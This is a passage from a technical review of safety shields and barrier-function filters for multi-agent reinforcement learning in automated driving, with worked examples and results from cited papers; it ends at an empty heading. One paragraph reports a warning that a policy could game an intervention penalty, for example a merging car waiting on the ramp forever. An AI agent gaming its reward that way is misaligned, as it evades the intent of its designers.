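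At the crossing, the algorithm might start with "both wait". Adding "go" for car 1 creates one new combination, in which car 1 goes and car 2 waits, and this is safe. Adding "go" for car 2 would then create "both go", so the algorithm rejects it. Car 1 has the right of way only because the algorithm considered it first.

Agents don't need to communicate after this calculation, but each must be able to work out the same description of the scene, such as the cars' relative positions. This condition fails if a parked van hides car 2 from car 1. Each shield must also be able to update its internal state without information about which actions the other agents chose.

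In grid tests with two agents, the central shield permitted an average of 23.3 of the 25 joint actions, and the decentralised shields permitted 22.1. The difference is small partly because two agents on a grid seldom compete for the same cell. At the crossing, by contrast, the split removes one of three safe joint actions. Agents committed no violations with either type of shield, and rewards were usually similar. Shields helped much more in a task where agents had momentum but observed only their relative positions. With random starting positions, unshielded agents committed about 116 violations per 100 test episodes and earned an average of 33 points, while agents with decentralised shields committed none and earned 81.

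The central shield for the grids took about five minutes to compute on a laptop, and splitting it took under 30 seconds. Because this method starts from a central shield, it still can't handle groups whose central shield can't be computed.

Brorholt and colleagues use no central shield, and their test is closer to road traffic. Ten cars drive in a single lane. The front car accelerates and brakes at random. Each of the other nine observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and once a second chooses an acceleration of −2, 0 or 2 m/s². The gaps must stay above 0 and below 200 m.

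A car cannot meet this requirement alone, because if the car behind hits it, both stop and the front car can no longer control the gap ahead. Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this problem by using one shield's guarantee as an assumption when computing the next. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. The next car's shield is computed on the assumption that the rearmost car will not hit it, and so on up the line. Each computation needs only the states of two neighbouring cars.

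Computing separate shields was much faster than computing a central one. For three cars, the team stopped computing a central shield after 12 hours, with less than 3% complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 m, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 m range, one local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine following cars could use a copy of it.

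No violations occurred in 1,000 test episodes. Policies were scored on the total of the gaps over 100 seconds, with lower scores being better. Cars with shields, trained one after another, scored 26,435, or an average gap of about 29 m. The best policy trained without shields scored 16,854, or roughly 19 m, but it drove so close that it risked crashes. Policies that took random but permitted actions averaged 71,871.

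This reasoning needs a starting point, but a crowded roundabout has no rearmost car to start from because every car has another behind it. Engineers also have to choose the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art".

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) allows guarantees that depend on one another in a circle. A contract is a set of promises, one for each agent, that together imply the overall requirement. A program checks all the promises at once and accepts the contract only if the agents can keep every promise from the start, whichever permitted actions they choose. At the crossing, car 2's promise to always wait makes it safe for car 1 to go. An alternative contract would have car 1 always wait.

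The program prepares a library of valid contracts before training. During training, the agents try the contracts for a few episodes at a time, and an algorithm favours those that earn the most reward. Priority at the crossing can therefore depend on the traffic rather than the order in which a program happened to consider the cars. The agents have to agree on a contract between episodes, but they don't need to communicate while driving.

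In three of the six test tasks, no set of ordinary independent shields could enforce the requirement. In the others, contracts improved the reward. However, the meaning of "safe" varied by task, with examples including not blocking a warehouse robot and not trying to lift an object without help. The driving task had only three cars, the first of which followed random rules, and the shields had to keep the gaps between them within limits.

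| Shield | Communication while driving | Tests | Violations | Reward | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | All proposed actions go to one shield | 2 agents on four grid maps | 0 | Higher than unshielded on 3 of 4 maps | Under 2 minutes; failed for more than 2 agents on these maps |
| Factored (ElSayed-Aly and colleagues) | Each agent communicates with the shield for its block | 2 agents on grids, 4 in navigation tasks | 0 | Lower than central on all 4 maps | Under 2 minutes |
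| Dynamic (Xiao and colleagues) | Nearby agents share states | 4 agents on grids, up to 12 with momentum | 0 with known motion | Higher than factored on grids | Repeated during driving; no analysis of time |
| Decentralised (Melcer and colleagues) | None | 2 agents on grids and with momentum | 0 | Usually similar to central | About 5 minutes for the central shield, under 30 seconds to split it |
| Assume-guarantee (Brorholt and colleagues) | None | 10 cars in one lane; a chemical plant | 0 | Gaps about 10 m longer than the best unshielded policy | 6.5 seconds for the cars |
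| Contract-based (Adalat and colleagues) | None | Six small tasks, one with 3 cars | 0, by proof | Higher than independent shields where those exist | 0.5 to 1 hour of training, plus time to build the library |

The rewards come from different tasks, so the table does not rank the six designs. The proofs imply zero violations in a simulator that matches the shield's model, so observing none there mainly confirms that the software implements the design correctly.

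### When some risk has to be allowed

On a two-lane road, any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line at the last moment. If the opponent in the traffic model can make that move, a collision may be unavoidable from almost every state, and an absolute shield would have no actions to permit in those states. Engineers can either assume the move never happens and exclude it from the model, or give it a probability.

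A probabilistic shield permits an action if the chance of a collision within the next h steps is at most ε, assuming the car drives as safely as possible after that action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a drone that delivers a package among buildings. At each step, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. With h = 20 and ε = 0, the drone has to fly a long way around. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it may fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. The drone learned faster and earned a higher reward with the two shields that allowed some risk than with the strict shield or no shield.

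The limit ε applies to each decision separately, so the risk accumulates over a trip. With ε = 0.1%, a car that takes the maximum allowed risk at each of 20 junctions has about a 2% chance of at least one collision.

Ideally, a shield would keep the total risk of a run below a limit for every policy, and would never interfere with a policy that already meets that limit. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always do both. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with known probabilities.

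The proof uses a very small example that is easy to restate in terms of traffic. A car takes road A or road B with equal probability, and on each road it can either wait or take a gap with a 2% crash risk. The crash risk for the whole trip must not exceed 1%.

- A policy that takes the gap only on road A has a total risk of 1%, so the shield must leave it alone.
- The same applies to a policy that takes the gap only on road B.
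- A policy that takes the gap on both roads has a risk of 2%, so the shield must interfere.

On road A, the shield's input includes the policy's choice to take the gap, but not what the policy would have done on road B. Permitting the gap on both roads fails to stop the third policy, and blocking it on either road interferes with a safe policy.

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about behaviour on the road the vehicle does not take. The optimistic shield proposed by Heck and colleagues assumes the safest behaviour there, so in this example it permits both gaps and the total risk reaches 2%. Their pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour and blocks both. It guarantees that the risk stays within the limit, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as an absolute shield. A third option is to decide in advance on which road to allow the risk. This keeps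 the guarantee and permits more than the pessimistic shield, although it still blocks some safe policies. Heck and colleagues built such shields step by step from records of past situations and actions, and found that a permissive one can require many records.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This does not contradict the point above, because their policy has to supply more information. The shield tracks a violation budget, which is the probability of failure still allowed, and at each step the policy must specify how it divides this budget among the possible next states. Before the roads split, a policy could assign 2% to road A and nothing to road B. The average is 1%, so the shield accepts the division and then blocks the gap on road B.

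Their main aim was to deal with uncertain probabilities. Suppose an operator has watched 1,000 drivers at a merge, and 20 of them did not make room. The estimated refusal rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. If the car may merge only when the rate is below 2.5%, a shield based on the estimate would permit the merge. A robust shield uses the upper bound, 3.1%, and blocks the merge. After 10,000 observations with 200 refusals, the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%, and the robust shield also permits the merge.

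If the range contains the true probabilities, which it does with a stated confidence, the risk over the whole run stays below the limit. In experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, shields based on single estimates could violate the limit, while the robust shields kept to it and earned more reward as the data increased. But this guarantee holds only if the data describes the traffic the car will meet. If the other cars are also learning, they may yield less often next month than they did when the operator collected the data.

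### Where the model and the road part ways

The backward calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model, which grows exponentially with the number of cars. A car with 100 positions and 4 speeds has 400 states. Two such cars have 160,000 joint states, and four have 25.6 billion. Current methods can handle some models with billions of states, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Computing a separate local shield for each car helps when each car interacts with only one or two others, as in a single lane. At a four-way junction, a car may conflict with traffic from all three other roads, so its local shield still has to cover several cars.

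Mistakes in the model are a more serious problem because the proof does not reveal them. Melcer and colleagues report that they wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before getting accurate ones, even though these modelled only two agents on a grid. The safety requirement can also be incomplete. Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, count a collision only when two agents end a step in the same cell. Two agents that swap neighbouring cells therefore count as safe, although on a road they would crash head-on. Melcer and colleagues explicitly forbid such swaps.

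Even a correct model does not help if the car's perception is wrong. If the vision software classifies a white lorry as open sky, the shield will permit actions that would be safe if the lorry were not there.

A broader model covers some of these errors but, like the allowance for wet roads, makes the cars more cautious. In the model of Brorholt and colleagues, cars can reverse at up to 10 m/s. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the front car brakes at 2 m/s², and the rear car does the same one second later. The rear car keeps closing in until both are reversing at 10 m/s, so it needs a starting gap of more than 30 m. If the front car could only brake to a standstill, 20 m would be enough, so the extra 10 m is needed only because the model lets the front car go from 20 m/s straight into reverse.

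Missing information has a similar effect. Yang and Yoshida tested shields for agents that observe only nearby cells, on 4×4 grids with nine obstacles. Two agents moving at random without a shield collided in 73% of runs. A cautious shield prevented every collision but often kept agents where they were, so both reached their targets in only about 5% of runs. A more permissive shield also prevented every collision, and 93% of runs succeeded when the agents could observe two cells in each direction. With three agents that could observe only one cell in each direction, success fell to 26%, and 41% of runs ended because the shield could not identify any action as safe, a situation in which a moving car would still have to act.

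None of these tests included steering on a real road layout. The ten-car platoon comes closest, but its cars can't change lanes, meet a pedestrian or lose sight of the car ahead.

The cells also introduce error. If cells are 5 m long and there is one empty cell between two cars, the cars' reference points may be anywhere from 5 to 15 m apart. A valid shield has to be safe at 5 m. Smaller cells reduce this uncertainty but multiply the number of states. With 10 cm cells, a 100 m stretch of a lane 3.5 m wide has 35,000 positions. With 28 speed levels, one car has almost a million states and two cars have almost a trillion, not counting the direction each car is pointing.

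## Barrier functions that correct steering and braking

With 10 cm cells, a shield for two cars needs almost a trillion states. A barrier function avoids cells by treating positions, speeds and steering angles as continuous quantities. It replaces the list of permitted actions with an inequality that a car's computer can check at every step. Finding a suitable function is the hard part, and the most obvious one, the gap to the next vehicle, can fail badly.

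### A limit on how fast the margin shrinks

Let h(x) be one of the margins that are at least zero in the safe set, such as the gap in metres between a car and a stationary lorry. The barrier condition limits how much of the margin the car may use up in one step:

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ)h(xₖ), where 0 < λ ≤ 1

With λ = 0.2, the car may use up a fifth of the remaining gap at each step, so a gap of 50 m may shrink to 40 m, then 32 m, then 25.6 m. A smaller λ makes the car approach more slowly. With λ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe.

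If the cars start in the safe set and meet this condition at every step, they stay in that set. The proof is by induction. At the start, h(x₀) ≥ 0. If h(xₖ) ≥ 0 at some step k, then (1 − λ)h(xₖ) ≥ 0 because 1 − λ is not negative. The condition therefore gives h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − λ)h(xₖ) ≥ 0, so the cars are also safe at the next step. If there are several requirements, each has its own margin and inequality, and the same argument applies to each.

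Many papers write the condition in continuous time as dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α limits how fast the margin may shrink per second, as λ does per step.

### The nearest permitted control

The filter uses this condition to correct the policy. If the policy proposes a control u₀, such as an acceleration and a steering angle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖²

subject to h(next state under u) ≥ (1 − λ)h(x) for every margin h, and u within the limits of the brakes and steering

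The solution is the permitted control closest to the proposed one, so this is a form of projection. If the margin at the next step is linear in the control, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve quickly enough for a moving vehicle.

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), a stationary lorry is 6.9 m ahead, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². With λ = 0.2, the gap can shrink by at most 1.38 m in the next 0.1 seconds. At constant speed the car would cover 1.40 m, and each 1 m/s² of braking shortens that distance by 0.005 m. The filter therefore replaces the proposed acceleration with braking at 4 m/s², the gentlest braking that meets the condition.

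### A correction that comes too late

In this example the filter finds a solution, but the crash is already certain. With 6 m/s² of braking, a car at 14 m/s needs about 16.3 m to stop. The filter does nothing at that distance because the condition allows the car to use up to a fifth of the gap in each step. At 14 m/s the car travels 1.4 m per step, which stays within that limit until the gap falls below 7 m.

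One step after the correction, the gap is 5.52 m and the speed is 13.6 m/s. The barrier condition allows the gap to shrink by at most 1.10 m in the next step, but the car travels 1.33 m even under full braking, so the optimisation problem has no admissible solution. If the car brakes fully from this point, it hits the lorry at about 39 km/h.

The induction proof is still correct, but it assumes that the car meets the condition at every step, which this car cannot do. A function is a control barrier function only if, in every state where it is at least zero, some control within the vehicle's limits meets the condition. The gap alone is therefore not a control barrier function for a car with limited braking.

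One remedy is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = gap − v²/(2b)

where v is the speed and b is the strongest braking available. Under full braking, the gap and the stopping distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant. If h is at least zero, full braking therefore always meets the condition. At a steady 14 m/s, the filter now intervenes when the gap falls below 23.3 m instead of 7 m.

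This function is valid only for a straight approach to a stationary obstacle, and only if b is correct. On a wet road, a filter that assumes 6 m/s² will again react too late. A valid formula is much harder to find when the other vehicles move and the cars steer as well as brake. Some filters avoid the need for a formula by simulating a complete stop and calculating the margin along it.

### One distance, two controls

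When several automated cars share a road, a margin usually depends on more than one car's control. Suppose two cars approach each other on a single-track lane at 11 m/s and 7 m/s, with a margin of 20 m between them. With λ = 0.1, this margin may shrink by up to 2 m in the next 0.1 seconds. At constant speed the cars cover 1.1 m and 0.7 m in that time, or 1.8 m in total, so neither has to brake.

A central filter solves one problem for both cars and lets them continue. But it needs every car's state and proposed action in one place at every step, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 120 with 16 cars to 496 with 32.

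The alternative is to split the permitted decrease so that each car may use at most half. Their total then cannot exceed the whole, so the induction proof still works, and each car can solve its own problem. In this example, each car may use 1 m. The slower car needs only 0.7 m, but the faster one would cover 1.07 m even under full braking. Its filter therefore finds no solution, although both cars could have continued safely.

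A 60:40 split would give the cars 1.2 m and 0.8 m, and both would pass, but they would have to agree on the shares in advance. If each car assumed it had the larger share, together they could use 120% of the permitted decrease.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements in *GCBF+*, using simulated robots with hand-designed barriers. The central version exceeded their computing limits with more than 32 robots, but they ran the equal split with up to 256. With α = 0.1, the equal split was about as safe as their own learned method, but many robots failed to reach their goals. With α = 1, which lets margins shrink faster, the robots' controls reached their physical limits and safety dropped.

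Constraints from different pairs can also conflict. The middle car in a queue of three might need to brake at 4 m/s² or more to protect the gap ahead, while its share of the constraint on the gap behind limits it to 3 m/s². No control satisfies both limits, although a central filter could resolve the conflict by making the rear car brake too. *Enforcing Cooperative Safety for Reinforcement Learning-based Mixed-Autonomy Platoon Control* (2024) uses a barrier designed to let the automated cars jointly improve the safety of the whole platoon. Where the behaviour of surrounding vehicles is unknown, it relies on predictions of that behaviour and a measure of the predictions' uncertainty.

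An automated car that encounters a human driver has to satisfy the whole barrier inequality by itself, whatever the human does, because the human has not agreed to satisfy any share of it.

### Lane changes on a simulated freeway

*Behavior Planning For Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Feedback Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Miao, 2020) added a barrier filter to a learned policy. Twice a second, the policy chose to keep its lane, change left or change right. A hundred times a second, a controller converted this choice into steering and acceleration that satisfied the barrier condition. If the controller found no solution, it tried the other two choices, starting with the one the policy rated higher. If all three failed, the car made an emergency stop.

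The tests simulated a three-lane freeway with 100 to 900 vehicles. Without the filter, the same learner crashed within a few steps of the start of each episode. Even after 2,000 training episodes in the lightest traffic, a lucky run lasted 18 steps. With the filter, every episode ran to its full length. Compared with a standard formula for human-like driving, the filtered policy gave better traffic flow and comfort in light traffic and similar results in heavy traffic.

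That version trained a single learner and treated all other vehicles as part of its environment. In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach for Safe and Efficient Behavior Planning*, Han, Zhou and colleagues extended the design to cars that learn together and share their states and camera data by radio. They tested it in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, and mainly compared it with MADDPG, a multi-agent learning algorithm that had a penalty for each collision but no filter. In the first 500 steps of one episode, the gap between vehicles never fell below 18.5 m with the filter, while MADDPG produced negative gaps, meaning collisions. Filtered episodes ran for their full 30 minutes, while MADDPG's ended after about 5 seconds. Most of the difference in total reward, 1,940 with the filter against 7 for MADDPG, therefore comes from how long the cars kept driving.

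A third set of results is less reliable. In their workshop paper, Han and colleagues report zero unsafe actions per episode with the filter and between 4,416 and 242,976 with MADDPG, depending on traffic density. Han and Miao had published the same counts in 2020, but for a different learning algorithm and as the number of actions that their filter changed. The counts cannot measure both, so they are weak evidence about MADDPG.

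The proof has weaknesses too. The margin is the gap minus a fixed 18.5 m. In simulations with 30 vehicles, speeds averaged 60 to 66 mph, and a car at 60 mph needs about 60 m to stop at 6 m/s². The 18.5 m may be enough behind a car that brakes normally, but not behind a stationary one.

The optimisation problem also includes a slack variable ζ, the amount by which the controller may miss the barrier condition, subject to a large penalty. The slack keeps the problem solvable but weakens the guarantee. If it never exceeds Z, the theorem guarantees that the margin never falls below −Z/λ. With λ = 0.2 and a slack of up to 1 m, the 18.5 m gap could shrink to 13.5 m. The theorem also assumes that the problem stays solvable with such a small slack, and this assumption fails for the car behind the lorry. The emergency stop is a fallback for such cases, but the theorem does not show that it prevents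 a collision.

Another problem with the published equations is that the filter can reject a lane change but cannot calculate how hard to brake to make one safe. A new acceleration changes a car's speed in the current step, but its position only in the next one. Since the margin contains only positions, no choice of acceleration or steering can affect whether the current step meets the condition.

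Han and colleagues conclude that the whole group is safe if every car solves its own problem. They treat each margin as a function of one car's state, but the gap also depends on the car ahead. The follower's equations therefore omit how much the gap shrinks when the car ahead brakes, unless the allowance for random disturbances is large enough to cover it.

### Red lights and sudden braking

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial-Temporal-Aware Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed distance with one that depends on speed:

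safe distance = c₁v + c₂(v²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)) + D

Here v and b are the speed and maximum deceleration of the following car, and v_f and b_f are those of the car in front. The first term allows for reaction time, the second allows for the difference between the two stopping distances, and D is a fixed buffer. Suppose c₁ is 0.5 s, c₂ is 1, D is 2 m and both cars can brake at 6 m/s². A car at 14 m/s then needs a gap of 9 m behind a car moving at the same speed, but 25.3 m behind a stationary one.

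The filter runs a barrier check on every available action, including lane changes, braking and three ranges of throttle. The policy can choose only from those that pass, and if none does, the car makes an emergency stop. The team tested the trained policies in CARLA with one vehicle programmed to drive dangerously. The table gives the percentage of test runs without a collision.

| Scenario | Danger | Filter | No filter | Filter, no radio |
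|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection, 3 connected cars | A car runs a red light | 94% | 20% | 44% |
| Highway, 3 connected cars and 1 other | A car brakes hard | 90% | 2% | Not tested |
| Dense highway, 5 connected cars and 4 others | A car brakes hard | 78% | 0% | 48% |

The policies without a filter had also trained under a cost limit, based on the distance to the nearest vehicle. In these emergencies, the cost limit alone was almost useless, and the filter made a large difference. When the first two scenarios were run without the dangerous vehicle, the filtered policies had no collisions.

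Even so, more than one run in five on the dense highway ended in a collision, far short of a hard guarantee. Zhang, Han and colleagues do not say what caused these collisions, but the design leaves several possible causes. There is no proof that the emergency stop works in time. The barrier check considers only the nearest vehicles ahead and behind, in the car's own lane and, for a lane change, in other lanes, so it could miss a car running a red light from the side. The optimisation problem, as printed, also places no limits on the control, so its solution could require harder braking than the car can deliver.

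With the filter in place, losing radio contact did more damage than anything else the team tested. At the intersection, the cars had no information about the red-light runner until it came into view. On the highway, they got no advance notice of other connected cars' lane changes. A barrier calculated from incomplete information can show a comfortable safety margin just before a crash.

### Barriers learned from samples

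For vehicles with complicated motion and limited controls, engineers may be unable to write down a valid barrier, but a neural network can learn one. Zhang, So and colleagues trained a graph neural network that takes an agent's neighbours within sensing range as input and outputs that agent's margin. The network accepts any number of neighbours, so every agent can use a copy of it in a group of any size. A neighbour's influence has to fade to zero at the edge of the sensing range. Otherwise the margin would jump whenever another agent came into range, and the proof would fail.

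Their theorem states that if such a function meets the barrier condition in every state, it keeps a group of any size safe. To find a candidate, the team trained two networks together, one for the barrier and one for the policy:

1. They run the current policy in simulation and collect states.
2. They label a state unsafe if it contains a collision. They label it safe if the policy avoids collisions for the next T steps, usually 32, and leave all other states unlabelled.
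3. They adjust the barrier network so that its output is positive in the safe states and negative in the unsafe ones, and both networks so that the barrier condition holds.
4. They also train the policy network to imitate the solution of the central optimisation problem, so that the agents do not have to solve it while moving.

The second step avoids labelling a state safe when a crash is already certain, such as a car 10 m behind a lorry at 50 km/h. An earlier version of the method required a positive margin in every collision-free state, including these, which no valid barrier can provide. Among agents with complicated motion, fewer than 10% reached their goal without colliding under the earlier version, compared with more than 55% under the new one.

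Training took about three hours with 8 agents. The team then tested the same networks with up to 1,024 agents. With simple motion and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of agents succeeded in groups of 256 and of 1,024, so up to about 20 agents in the larger group could have collided or failed to reach their goals. Eight small real drones also swapped positions without colliding.

Deadlocks became more common as more agents shared the same space. The learned barrier prevents collisions but does not resolve deadlocks, so fewer agents reached their goals. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with a collision penalty nearly always reached their goals, but they collided more often as the space filled up.

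The agents, which included a simple model of a steered car, moved between random points in open space, without the lanes or right-of-way rules of road traffic. The method also relies on every agent following the same learned policy, which rules out mixed traffic.

### From samples to every state

The theorem requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, but training tests it only at sampled states. If training succeeds completely, the condition holds at those states by a small margin, 0.02 in the settings of Zhang, So and colleagues, but it may still fail at states between them. A barrier that met the theorem's requirements would keep all agents safe whenever they started within its safe set. In the team's experiments, however, the share of agents that avoided collisions depended on the training settings. It dropped when the team looked only 4 steps ahead to label the states, and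 also when they raised α to 100.

Extending the check to the states between samples requires a bound on how quickly the condition can change. Suppose each state variable runs from 0 to 1, and the margin by which the condition holds changes by at most 5 per unit change in the variables. A margin of 0.02 at one sample then covers a box 0.008 wide, extending 0.004 from the sample in each direction. Covering the full range takes 125 such boxes for one variable, about 30 billion for the five variables that describe one car, and about 10²¹ for the ten that describe two cars.

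Verification software reduces this work by calculating a lower bound on the margin by which the condition holds across a whole box of states. If the bound is at least zero, the condition holds everywhere in the box. If the bound is negative, the software divides the box and tries again, until it has covered the region or found a state that violates the condition. Large boxes are often enough where the margin is large, so the software needs small ones only near states where the condition almost fails. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of cars.

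A successful check proves that the learned function is a barrier for the vehicle model used, but only if the checked region contains every state where the function is at least zero. Otherwise the cars could leave the region while the function was still positive and reach states the software never checked.

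## Training while a filter changes the vehicle's actions

A filter that prevents collisions also changes the data the policy learns from. When the filter intervenes, the policy proposes one action but the car carries out another, and the outcome results from the second. If the training program ignores this mismatch, the policy may never learn to drive safely without the filter.

### One training step

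Take again the merging car whose policy proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² when the filter permits at most 0.5. With projection, one training step goes like this:

1. The policy receives the observation s and proposes u₀ = 2.
2. The filter changes this to u = 0.5.
3. The car accelerates at 0.5 m/s² for a tenth of a second, reaches a new state s′ and earns a reward r.
4. The program stores a record of the step, which the learning algorithm uses to update the policy.

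The record contains s, r, s′ and an action. Krasowski and colleagues list four options for which action to store. The program can store the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or the executed action. It can also store two records, one using the second option and one using the third.

### Which action to record

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the executed action. Otherwise, if the filter reduced an acceleration of 2 to 0.5, the critic would learn to associate the results of accelerating at 0.5 with an acceleration of 2. Han and colleagues trained the critic on the executed action for their connected cars.

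Off-policy algorithms are well suited to training on executed actions because they can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose. They estimate Q(s, u), the future reward after action u in state s, by moving the estimate towards r + γQ(s′, u′), where r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and s′ and u′ are the next state and action. If the car will still have a filter at the next step, u′ should be an action that the filter permits. *Beyond Safe Execution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore passes each proposed next action through the filter before estimating its value.

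On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that every recorded action came from the current policy. Suppose the policy draws its proposals from a bell curve with mean μ = 2 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. A basic on-policy update moves the mean in proportion to

A(u − μ)/σ²

where A is how much better the result was than average. The executed action, 0.5, is three standard deviations below the mean, so the factor multiplying A is −6. For a proposal one standard deviation away, it would be 2 or −2. The update is therefore unusually large, and it can go in the wrong direction. If the corrected action earned less than average, A is negative and the mean rises, moving further from the permitted range.

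Storing the proposed action avoids this problem because it treats the filter as part of the car. The policy learns what happens when it requests 2 m/s², whatever the car then does. This is consistent as long as the filter stays the same, but the learned values may be wrong if engineers later change or remove it.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the options on a simulated quadrotor. The table shows how often the filter still had to replace an action after training, when it picked replacements at random from the permitted actions.

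| Stored record | PPO (on-policy) | TD3 (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 23% of steps | 12% of steps |
| Proposed action with a penalty | 10% | 13% |
| Executed action | 86% | 7% |
| Both | 41% | 6% |

Storing only executed actions left PPO dependent on the filter for most of the flight, while TD3 performed well with all four records. The smaller differences in the TD3 column could be due to chance, because results varied between training runs.

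### How a filter flattens the learning signal

The filter makes the merging car accelerate at 0.5 m/s² whether the policy proposes 1, 2 or 3 m/s², so all three proposals earn the same reward. An algorithm that stores proposed actions therefore doesn't learn to prefer 1 to 3, or a permitted action to either. An algorithm that stores executed actions gets no data about accelerating at 2 m/s², so its critic must estimate the value of that action from other actions. If the estimate is too high, the policy keeps proposing 2 m/s², and the filter prevents the crash that would have corrected the estimate.

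Li, Wang and colleagues observed a policy getting worse as it trained with a filter in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. They started with a policy that imitated recorded drives, and the filter corrected 3.3% of its steps. After one of the comparison methods trained the policy further on value estimates alone, the filter corrected 37% of its steps. In tests with the filter off, the share of drives completed safely fell from 70% to 42%.

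A policy's dependence on a filter matters less if the filter is never removed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training behind a filter need not reduce the policy's final performance. A fixed filter and a fixed environment form a new fixed environment, in which ordinary learning methods still work. If the filter blocks only unsafe actions, the best safe behaviour remains available. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) stresses using the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

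Adding a filter only after training can cause different problems. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) explain in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that the policy may then swing back and forth at the edge of the safe region or get stuck before reaching its goal. Their method simulates the next few steps with the filter's corrections included, then updates a temporary copy of the value estimates before the vehicle moves. In grid worlds, even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path. However, their argument that the method finds the best behaviour assumes static surroundings, so it does not apply to traffic.

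There are still reasons to reduce dependence on the filter. The convergence argument requires a fixed environment, but other cars change the environment as they learn. Errors in the filter are also more dangerous when it corrects actions often. If it has to correct 37% of steps instead of 0.7%, a mistake in its vehicle model has about fifty times as many chances to cause a crash.

### Penalising and learning from corrections

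The simplest remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action. A constant penalty favours permitted proposals over forbidden ones, but it is the same for a proposal of 1 m/s² as for one of 3 m/s². A penalty of (u₀ − u)² grows with the size of the change. In the merging example, it is 0.25 for a proposal of 1 m/s², 2.25 for 2 m/s² and 6.25 for 3 m/s², so it pushes the policy towards the permitted range.

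In the experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a constant penalty was enough to improve performance. They warn that in other tasks the policy could exploit the penalty in unintended ways. A merging car, for example, could avoid every correction by waiting on the ramp forever.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned policies on a new map with an intervention penalty, using a filter that prevented every collision during training. In tests without the filter, collisions fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre, which is still about one every 25 km. Most of the drop came in the first 40 training iterations. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the rate only to 0.59. A reward based on a barrier function reduced collisions about as much as the penalty, but using it without a filter led to 0.96 collisions per kilometre during training.

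Another remedy trains the policy to imitate the corrected action. On steps where the filter intervened, the program reduces the squared difference between the policy's output and the executed action. This gives the policy a direct target, but the corrected action may address only the immediate danger. For example, if a car reaches the end of the ramp too fast, the filter makes it brake there, although slowing down earlier would have been better.

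SOAR-Flow, the method in *Beyond Safe Execution*, therefore combines imitation with a network that predicts how often the filter will intervene later in the drive. The policy learns to choose actions that lower this prediction. As the predicted interventions decrease, the program gives less weight to both the imitation and the prediction, so the policy can find better behaviour than the filter's corrections. The filter's safety limits don't change during training.

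The prediction and the imitation both helped. The filter corrected 0.7% of steps with the full method, compared with 2.0% without the prediction and 5.0% without the imitation. With the filter switched off, the full method completed every test drive safely, compared with 92% of drives without the prediction and 86% without the imitation.

*FAITH* (2026) uses no explicit safety term in the policy's reward. The policy learns to maximise its reward while the filter is active, so it adapts to the filter's interventions. A merging car can therefore learn to avoid corrections that slow it down, but it has no incentive to avoid corrections that don't reduce its reward.

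### Differentiating through the filter

With some filters, the program can calculate how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. In the merging example, the executed action u is the smaller of the proposal u₀ and 0.5. If the proposal is below 0.5, a small change in it changes the executed action by the same amount. Above 0.5, a small change has no effect, so the derivative is zero and the policy receives no signal from the reward.

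With two controls, such as acceleration and steering, projection can preserve part of the learning signal. If the filter's limit is a straight line on a graph of acceleration against steering, projection removes the part of the signal perpendicular to the line and keeps the part parallel to it. The policy can therefore learn which permitted combination of braking and steering works best, but it still needs a penalty or imitation to learn to stay within the limit.

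In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues describe a 2020 argument by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that policy gradient methods must include the projection in the gradient to learn stably. Krasowski and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is necessary in practice or whether an intervention penalty is enough.

### Widening the permitted range

A filter can also begin with strict limits and relax them as the policy improves. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes probabilistic shields that can do this by raising their risk threshold, and can lower it if the policy starts to approach unsafe regions. A merging car might begin with a limit of 0.1% risk per decision and later be allowed 0.5%, which would let it practice with tighter gaps.

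Raising the filter's threshold accepts more risk, which a hard guarantee does not permit. A filter with a hard guarantee can allow more actions only if engineers learn more about the vehicle or its surroundings, for example by measuring how well the vehicle brakes. Changing the filter during training also violates the convergence results' assumption that the environment is fixed.

### Violations during and after training

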